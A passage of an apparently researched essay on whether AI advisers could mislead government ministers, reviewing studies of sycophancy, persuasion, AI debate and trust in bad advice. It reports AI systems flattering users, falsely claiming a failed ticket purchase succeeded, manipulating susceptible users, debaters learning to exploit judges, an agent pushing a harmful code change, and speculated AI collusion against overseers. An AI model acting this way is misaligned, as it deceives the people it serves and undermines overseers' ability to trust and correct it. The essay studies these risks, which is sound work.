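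A government that screened AI briefings for manipulative phrases would therefore learn something about how the system behaves, but not much about whether it was changing ministers' minds. It would also miss the most worrying method, which is leaving out evidence. None of the eight tactics covers omission, so the selective briefing on pooled waiting lists would be scored as free of manipulation. The cards in the comparison group were one-sided too.

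### Flattery and the search for approval

Unlike hidden goals, which researchers add for experiments, approval is a goal that developers have trained into real products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought that this reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them when it shouldn't.

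OpenAI had a weak warning before the release, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then started to withdraw it three days later.

The users' approval was part of the problem, and a government could easily repeat this mistake. A department that chose its AI adviser by asking ministers which one they preferred might unintentionally select for flattery.

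Simulations show how manipulative a model could become if it is trained to win users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model this way with simulated users. A booking assistant learned to say it had bought a ticket when the purchase had failed. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would thank it for doing so.

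When only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were open to manipulation, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everybody else. Standard tests for sycophancy often found nothing unusual. Adding safety examples to the training hardly changed the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no effect. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad advice. Still, training on approval led the chatbot to single out the users it could influence, even though it had no aim to do so. The case for the danger assumed that an AI would need such an aim to pick out susceptible officials.

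Competition may also push models towards deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Despite instructions to stay truthful, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.

More recent work suggests that human ratings may not be the main source of flattery in the models people use. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by about 9 and 11 percentage points in two of the collections and by only 1.5 points in the third. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right.

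Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after later training on preferences. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

I don't think this rules out approval as a cause of flattery. The three models were small, and their developers, unlike OpenAI, didn't train them on thumbs-up ratings from millions of users. The example answers may also pass on flattery from older systems, since OpenAI, for one, uses answers written by existing models as well as by people. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model built to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favoured replies that were more likely to distort a user's judgement. But the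 new results mean that a developer couldn't get rid of flattery just by collecting better ratings.

The most relevant finding for an AI that advises a leader may be that remembered details about the user can make models too agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before the user's question, the models endorsed claims they should have challenged about 7 percentage points more often. By contrast, personal details had added less than half a point to an AI's power to change minds. So at present, an AI with personal details about a minister seems more likely to agree with her mistakes than to talk her into new ones. That is a danger for leaders who, like Krafton's chief executive, already have a bad idea when they consult a chatbot.

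Models can also use deception simply to finish a task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a security test in July 2026 tried to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept a harmful change, which a human reviewer refused.

### What developers and the law do about it

Before the April GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-release test enforced them. After the update, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. That policy would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had applied it then.

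Google reports tests for harmful manipulation in the document that accompanies Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related behaviour in public documents about their models. Akbulut and colleagues note that standards for testing manipulation are still at an early stage, so reassuring results from different companies may not mean the same thing.

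The EU's AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. These results are hard to test for before a model is released, because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether the model is capable of it. They can observe how the model argues, and Akbulut and colleagues say developers should measure this as well.

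A definition of manipulation that depends on harm works better for scams than for government decisions. A pensioner who loses her savings to a chatbot has clearly been harmed. But if a minister approves an expensive scheduling platform after reading a slanted briefing, the harm may take years to appear, and her successors will disagree about whether it was harm at all. Somebody would also have to show that she approved the platform because of the briefing.

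### From one chat to months of advice

The people in these experiments were mostly online survey participants, talking to a stranger about a policy they had no power over. A minister has officials who can object, rivals who would welcome her mistakes, and a reason to care whether the advice is right. She also knows that she is talking to an AI. AI was still more persuasive than humans among participants who already knew a lot about an issue, by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But even a well-informed participant knows far less about hospitals, for example, than a health department does.

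Other differences make a leader easier to influence. Campaigns struggle to persuade voters partly because voters ignore them, and the researchers avoided that problem by paying people to take part. A minister reads her briefings because it's her job, and her AI adviser can repeat its argument before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

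The persuaders in these studies were also strangers, and the researchers caution that AI might not be more persuasive than people the listener knows and trusts. The minister's longtime aide might therefore hold his own against a new AI, but after a year of good forecasts, she may trust the AI more. None of the participants had ever seen the AI's advice turn out well. In the story of the politician and his aide, the politician believed the AI mainly because he had.

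## Whether judging a plan is easier than making one

The politician in the story trusted his AI because its earlier advice had worked out. A minister who doesn't want to rely on an adviser's record can judge the advice itself. She couldn't have written the ten-step plan for surgery, but she may be able to tell whether it is good, just as people who can't cook can tell whether soup tastes good. Much work on using advanced AI safely assumes that people can recognise a good answer they could not have produced.

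In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation, using software as an example. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second AI points to a suspected bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. If the principle holds for political strategy, a minister could make good use of an AI adviser far more capable than she is. If it doesn't, requiring her approval adds little protection, even if she reads the advice carefully.

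### Christiano, Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended the principle in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He argued from practical experience that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He called Yudkowsky's opposing claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In the same post, he wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, so he wasn't assuming that AI is harmless.

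Everyday examples support him. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and testing a computer chip takes far less skill than designing it. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. In other cases, checking can be harder than making. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program someone else might write, whether it will stop.

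In practice, people can refuse what they can't judge. If a program is so complicated that nobody can tell whether it will ever stop running, the customer can ask for a simpler version, and a minister can do the same with a plan. But she has no reason to ask if she has misread the plan and thinks she understands it.

John Wentworth, another researcher on AI alignment, believes buyers misjudge things in this way all the time. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched in depth almost anything he has bought for his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, he would find a fault he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because he didn't know what to look for, the manufacturer had little reason to fix it. He thinks the same will happen when people delegate work to AI, because they are unclear about what they want and can't tell which details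 matter. The scheduling platform in the waiting-list plan had this kind of fault. Its features may all have worked, but the minister never checked what it would cost to leave.

One reply is that Wentworth would have made many more mistakes if he had tried to build the refrigerator himself. Christiano claims that checking is easier than making, and he is probably right about refrigerators and most health plans. But checking can still be too hard. If a sound plan for surgery takes 1,000 hours of expert work and a proper check takes 100, a minister with two hours cannot check it properly.

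She can pay experts to do it for her, but then she has to know which experts to believe. Wentworth's earlier essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer used cowpox to protect his wife and children against the disease. The king could have paid for any treatment, but thousands of healers claimed to have one and he couldn't tell who was right. A trial could have shown that cowpox worked, but somebody would first have had to pick it out from all the candidates, and then finish the trial before the king fell ill.

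In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect an AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on how it affects a huge and partly unknown world. He also thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in the relevant field. He was writing about actions drastic enough to protect the world from badly built AI, which are very different from plans to reduce hospital waiting lists.

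People sometimes approve things they can't fully explain. A regulator may license a drug that nobody fully understands if patients who took it in a trial did better than those who didn't. She doesn't need an explanation if she has a good test, so Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for plans that nobody can test first.

### From proofs to political strategy

A formal proof is about as easy to check as an AI's work can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At five seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need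 almost twelve years to read it. Yet Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI behind a proof like this, because a false step makes the check fail.

People still have to check that a formal proof proves the statement they wanted. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, since mathematicians agree on what it says. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best for him by his own long-term values. Even if the logic were perfect, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. Similarly, an AI could prove that a plan gives the shortest average wait in a mathematical model of the health service. The minister would still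 need to know whether the model resembled her hospitals, and whether the average wait was what she cared about most.

Software is harder to check than a formal proof. Wei notes that a team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, while others can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth describes paying a contractor for part of an app and being unable to confirm that the code has no security holes. Both can be right, because anyone who opens a broken page can see that it is broken, but a security hole may stay hidden until someone looks in the right place.

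Some government policies can be tested fairly. The minister could introduce evening operating sessions at twenty hospitals chosen at random, compare them with twenty others, and have a useful answer within a year or so. She can't do this with a reorganisation of the whole service or a strategy for winning an election. The results come late, other events affect them, and she can't see what would have happened without the plan.

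Even after a clear failure, she may not be able to tell which advice was bad. Wentworth gives the example of an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the product will fail 63% of the time, but a failure raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake from 1% to only 1.6%. When a reform with many parts collapses, an adviser responsible for one part can plausibly blame the others.

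### The Deception Chess games

Chess is a convenient test of whether people can judge advice from someone who may be lying, because strong players see much more than weak ones and a computer can show afterwards which moves were good. In October 2023, a forum user called Zane proposed games in which a weak player would take advice from three stronger players, one of them honest and two who secretly wanted the weak player to lose.

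*Deception Chess* (2023) is Zane's account of the first game, in which the player, Alex, beat a computer that Zane estimated was rated 1200 to 1300. Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect about 9% of the points.

Alex did it without working out who was lying. At the end he put 70% on aphyer being the honest adviser, but aphyer was lying and Zane was the honest one. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers. He thought every move he made had the support of at least one adviser, counted agreement among all three as a strong signal, and avoided positions that seemed risky. The advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not otherwise have considered. He found it much easier to judge whether a move would leave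 him better off than the alternatives would than to work out the best move.

That is good evidence that judging moves was easier for Alex than finding them, but much weaker evidence that he could resist deception. Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he had the chance. Aphyer thought that with fifteen more moves he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex, who had already played one of his suggestions without asking the others about it.

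One lie helped Alex. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a danger that the queen would get trapped, and Alex chose something more cautious. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real. At move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but the others were suspicious and Alex played something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should sometimes hold back good advice that looks like a trick.

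Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess. His advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, where ratings run higher than in official play. Max had trouble with chess notation and once moved a different pawn from the one his advisers had suggested. At move 22, Blake, a dishonest adviser, told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook immediately. The computer then took his queen, and he lost.

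Afterwards Max said he was sure Blake was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly identified the other with 90% confidence. So Max ended the game with a better idea than Alex of whom to distrust, though the blunder may have shown him that Blake was lying.

Zane worried that the wider gap in skill had helped the liars. The advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. But spotting the blunder at move 22 required no deep analysis, because the computer took the queen on the next move. With a few more minutes, Conor could probably have shown Max the problem on the board. If an adviser tells a minister that a decision can't wait, she may likewise miss even a simple flaw in the plan.

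Two games are too few to show much, since one win in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The games also had different players, advisers and skill gaps, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Nobody played a comparison game with three honest advisers, and Max might have lost that too. Some readers argued that confusion and time pressure belong in the test, since real decision-makers suffer from both and good advisers should help with them. That is reasonable, but separating those problems from the effect of the lies would take many more games, and Zane never organised a third.

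### How AI debate is meant to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more formal way to set advisers against each other, called debate. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The method is meant for work that even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) predicts that this will include the full output of an AI agent working on its own. Developers could use the verdicts to train AI systems, and a decision-maker could use the arguments to make up her mind.

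Suppose one AI tells the minister that a plan will save £40 million, which is the sum of 1,024 items, and another AI disputes the total. She asks both for the subtotal of each half of the list. Because they disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half, so she splits that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single item, perhaps the rent on one clinic, and an accountant can look it up. She has found an error in a calculation she could never have checked in full, and an AI that expects this has less reason to lie.

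Most plans are harder to divide up. The last point of disagreement could be a prediction that surgeons will accept the new platform, which no accountant can look up. An honest AI might also have good reason to think a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, which researchers call the obfuscated argument problem. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since made progress on this problem by changing the rules of debate, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

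Debate also depends on the two AIs staying opponents. In economic models of competing advisers, much can stay hidden when neither adviser wants it known. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would learn to cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. In one of his examples, an AI asked to check a dangerous design approves it in return for a share of what the designer gains. This scenario assumes the AIs can reason reliably about each other's code, which is a much stronger assumption than two AIs making the same mistake.

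### Debate experiments with weaker judges

The first successful experiments on debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that, with the text still hidden, debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text that year, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge hadn't seen. Such quotations could still help a minister who hasn't read the documents behind a plan.

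*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) tested questions on which two AI models disagreed, including mathematical problems with images. Judges were consistently more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, which used a single adviser. In many consultancy sessions, the adviser persuaded the judge much more often than it was right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by people on subjects most of them knew little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other people questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two statements. The researchers also tested groups of people and weaker AI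 judges.

| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| One person, tested afterwards on a related claim | Debate | 51% | 58% |
| Group of people, with weighted votes | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The single adviser failed because it argued for true and false statements alike, so it could push people away from the truth as easily as towards it. Debate did better, raising individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would be right half the time, though, so people who had read a debate did only somewhat better than chance. The improvement may also look bigger than it was, because the people who read debates started about 10 points below those who heard from one adviser, although they finished 9 points ahead.

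Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over to related claims, but chance could easily explain that improvement, so it is unclear whether people learned anything about the subject beyond the claim under debate. People who were less confident at the start benefited more from debate, so it may be less useful to a minister who has already made up her mind. However, people who were highly confident after a debate were more likely to be right.

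Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved slightly and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though its decline could be due to chance. Using several AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. On panels with different kinds of judges, minorities with the wrong answer gave it up more often. If a department asked several copies of one model to settle a dispute, discussion could lead them to abandon the correct answer.

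### When an opposing adviser helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers a computer could check. One AI proposed a solution and a critic examined it. Unlike the debaters in most earlier studies, the critic could agree with the solution, so it never had to defend a position it thought was wrong.

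The researchers tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges. They compared debate, which adds a critic, with hearing only from the AI that proposed the solution. Their main score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as they did without the critic.

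The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge. Those judges also checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic was added, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Since both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

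Something similar could happen in a government office. Officials who would have examined a plan themselves might instead ask a second AI for its opinion and send the minister a page on where the two systems disagree, without anyone having checked the plan.

The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests a department could get much of the value of debate from a single independent critique. But all of these tasks had answers that a computer could check, so it is still unknown whether this works for strategy.

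An AI critic can help a minister most by finding something she can have checked. If it reports that a scheduling platform like the one in her plan cost £60 million elsewhere, an official can look up the contract. Once he has confirmed the price, the critic's motives no longer matter much. But if the critic warns that the platform will weaken surgeons' independence, the AI defending the plan can reply that the platform will make treatment fairer. Both concerns are reasonable, and the minister has no quick way to tell which should take priority.

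A reader of the second chess game thought the basic weakness of AI debate was that a judge far less able than the debaters can follow only general principles, and either side can find a principle to support its case. The right choice depends on details that the judge can't assess. "Develop your pieces" is usually good advice in chess, but a novice can't tell from it whether to move a particular knight. Similarly, a minister can't tell from the principle "competition lowers costs" whether to sign a particular contract.

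The minister can ask both AIs for more specific arguments that she can test. She could ask the critic for the most damaging claim that her officials could verify this week, and ask the first AI what result in the next three months would show that its plan was failing. Their answers would not reveal every flaw. If neither AI could answer, she would know that she was choosing between general principles and could prefer a smaller or more easily reversible step.

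It is uncertain whether critics will keep up as AI plans become more sophisticated. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. They also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, which compared several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the stronger system improved.

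Training AI systems through debate may improve them, but it could also teach them to fool the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to train debaters on mathematical reasoning. The training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. An adviser that had learned a minister's mistakes this way could choose plans that would pass her review, and a critic would protect her only if it noticed what she missed.

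## Whether people notice when AI advice is bad

A minister who can't judge a particular plan might still learn over time whether her adviser is reliable. People usually stop trusting a colleague who keeps getting things wrong, and they might do the same with an AI. Most persuasion experiments can't test this, because each participant has only one conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people take advice from the same AI five times in a row.

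### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each had two possible answers, only one of them right, and on average people did no better than a coin toss. In one question, a person floating in a swimming pool in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock pushes aside its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial run with 90 students, 19% got this right.

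Participants also said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed it to lie. The participants knew only that their adviser might sometimes be wrong.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. The researchers gave some groups the correct answer after every conversation and gave the others no feedback.

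In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser had the harder task of persuading the student to give up a correct answer.

| Fifth question | Adviser's earlier record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
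|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

In the third experiment, students who got feedback learned whom to trust. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, students who had just heard four false arguments in a row were no warier than those who had heard four true ones. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

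The students had noticed some difference between good and bad advice, though. During the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. But resisting one falsehood did not make students more suspicious of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A minister might likewise dismiss a strange staffing forecast and still accept a strange cost estimate the next day.

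Even students who knew the adviser was bad sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, those who got feedback on the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong, and thought accidental error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them. A health department would need to know the cause, because it might keep a system that makes accidental errors but should remove one that is working against it.

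### A good record followed by a lie

Feedback also made one kind of deception easier. When the adviser told the truth four times and then argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 38% of the students without feedback and 67% of those with it. With roughly 50 students in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

It was reasonable for the students who were misled to defer to the adviser. Both times it had disagreed with them before, feedback had shown that it was right and they were wrong, although they had felt sure. Sobel's theory of credibility describes this kind of betrayal, and here it worked on real people after four short conversations. So feedback protects a minister from an AI that is consistently wrong, but not from one that gives good advice until the right moment to mislead her.

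An AI may not need much of a track record to persuade people. In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but chance could explain the increase. Trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed its mistakes.

### Human advisers, truth and the people who resisted

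The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was human. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%.

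This doesn't show that a minister would trust an AI over an experienced aide. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and some gave very poor reasons, such as that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". People might reasonably distrust such an adviser even after feedback showed that the adviser's answer was right.

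Mercier's account of open vigilance suggests that true claims should be easier to defend than false ones. Jones and colleagues found this only in certain conditions. Pooling the experiments, they estimated that the AI did about 17 percentage points better arguing for a true answer than a false one when the listener was 90% sure of the opposite answer, but only about one point better when the listener was undecided (50% sure). They found no sign of this advantage when the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, so conversation seems to help people find flaws.

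But confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge. People were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers had chosen questions that fool people, so a surgeon's confidence about surgery should be much more reliable. It is less clear how reliable people's confidence is outside their own field, such as a politician's confidence about surgery.

People who enjoy thinking hard resisted best. Psychologists call this trait the need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average was about four percentage points harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability got more answers right at the start but were no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts.

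Flattery was the AI tactic most consistently associated with success, even when it came in the AI's opening message, before the AI had much evidence of whether the person would agree. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

These experiments are only a rough guide to how well a minister would judge AI advice. Participants in the first three were undergraduates at one American university, nobody earned anything for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. A minister has months and a staff to help her judge advice, and her reputation is at stake. But the students got immediate, indisputable feedback, while a minister's will often be late and open to argument.

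### When the assistant has a hidden aim

The advisers in those experiments argued openly for an answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that seemed to be helping people choose. The 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

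Each participant talked to one of three assistants. One was neutral and tried to help, one had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. Sabour and colleagues give two figures for the neutral assistant in the financial decisions, 28% and 36%, but both are well below 60%.

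Most people didn't seem to notice when the assistant had a hidden aim. In the financial decisions, 87% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant. When they commented on it afterwards, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The researchers hadn't asked directly about motives, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

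The tactics therefore seem to have made the manipulation more noticeable without making it more effective. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggested the same. A capable adviser that wanted to avoid suspicion would have good reason to sound ordinary and simply recommend the wrong thing. But nobody in Sabour's experiment lost money by choosing badly. People spending their own savings, or a minister who must defend a purchase in parliament, would presumably examine the alternatives more carefully.

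### Asking for reasons

A minister who doubts an AI's recommendation can ask the AI to explain it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts, the innovations were entries in a competition on global health equity, and the AI was GPT-4.

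Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Evaluators who saw written reasons followed the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only recommendations. Persuasive and consistent reasons had the most influence, which suggests that evaluators took coherence as a sign that the recommendation was right. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explanations increased deference even when the AI was wrong.

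Evaluators in both AI groups still did better than those who worked alone. A department that cared only about average quality would use the AI and could leave out the explanations. A more worrying, though tentative, result is that explanations may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Such mistakes are hard to learn from, because evaluators don't find out whether an unfunded idea would have succeeded.

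People do examine reasons to some extent. In MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than verdicts alone did, and could be more persuasive than honest explanations. But they had less effect when they were illogical, for example when the reason had nothing to do with the headline.

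That kind of check would catch a careless adviser, but not an argument that follows from a false premise. If an AI tells the minister that a platform saved another country £90 million, and that her own health service is twice the size, she can easily follow the reasoning, but somebody still has to find out whether the other country saved that much.

### Challenging the answer

She could also push back. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did so. The employees had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 answered the first challenges with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be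 transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, objected that the model dates from 2023, doubted that the business case had a correct answer, and said that a student might defend an answer against a professor in much the same way. He is right that a system doesn't manipulate anyone just by defending its answer. If a minister challenges a sound forecast, she should want the AI to hold its position and produce more evidence. If it instead apologises without changing anything and then praises her, it comes closer to manipulation,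 because it gives her no reason to believe the conclusion. Walsh describes how GPT-4 argued, but doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of it.

Still, the study points to a limit on cross-examination, which can help a minister only if the AI responds differently when it is wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI had instructions never to change its position, but it backed down in 8% of the conversations where it was defending a wrong answer and in one of the 1,467 where it was defending a right one. An adviser that backs down was therefore almost certainly wrong. But if a minister thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and the adviser defends it without backing down, she should raise her estimate only to 52%.

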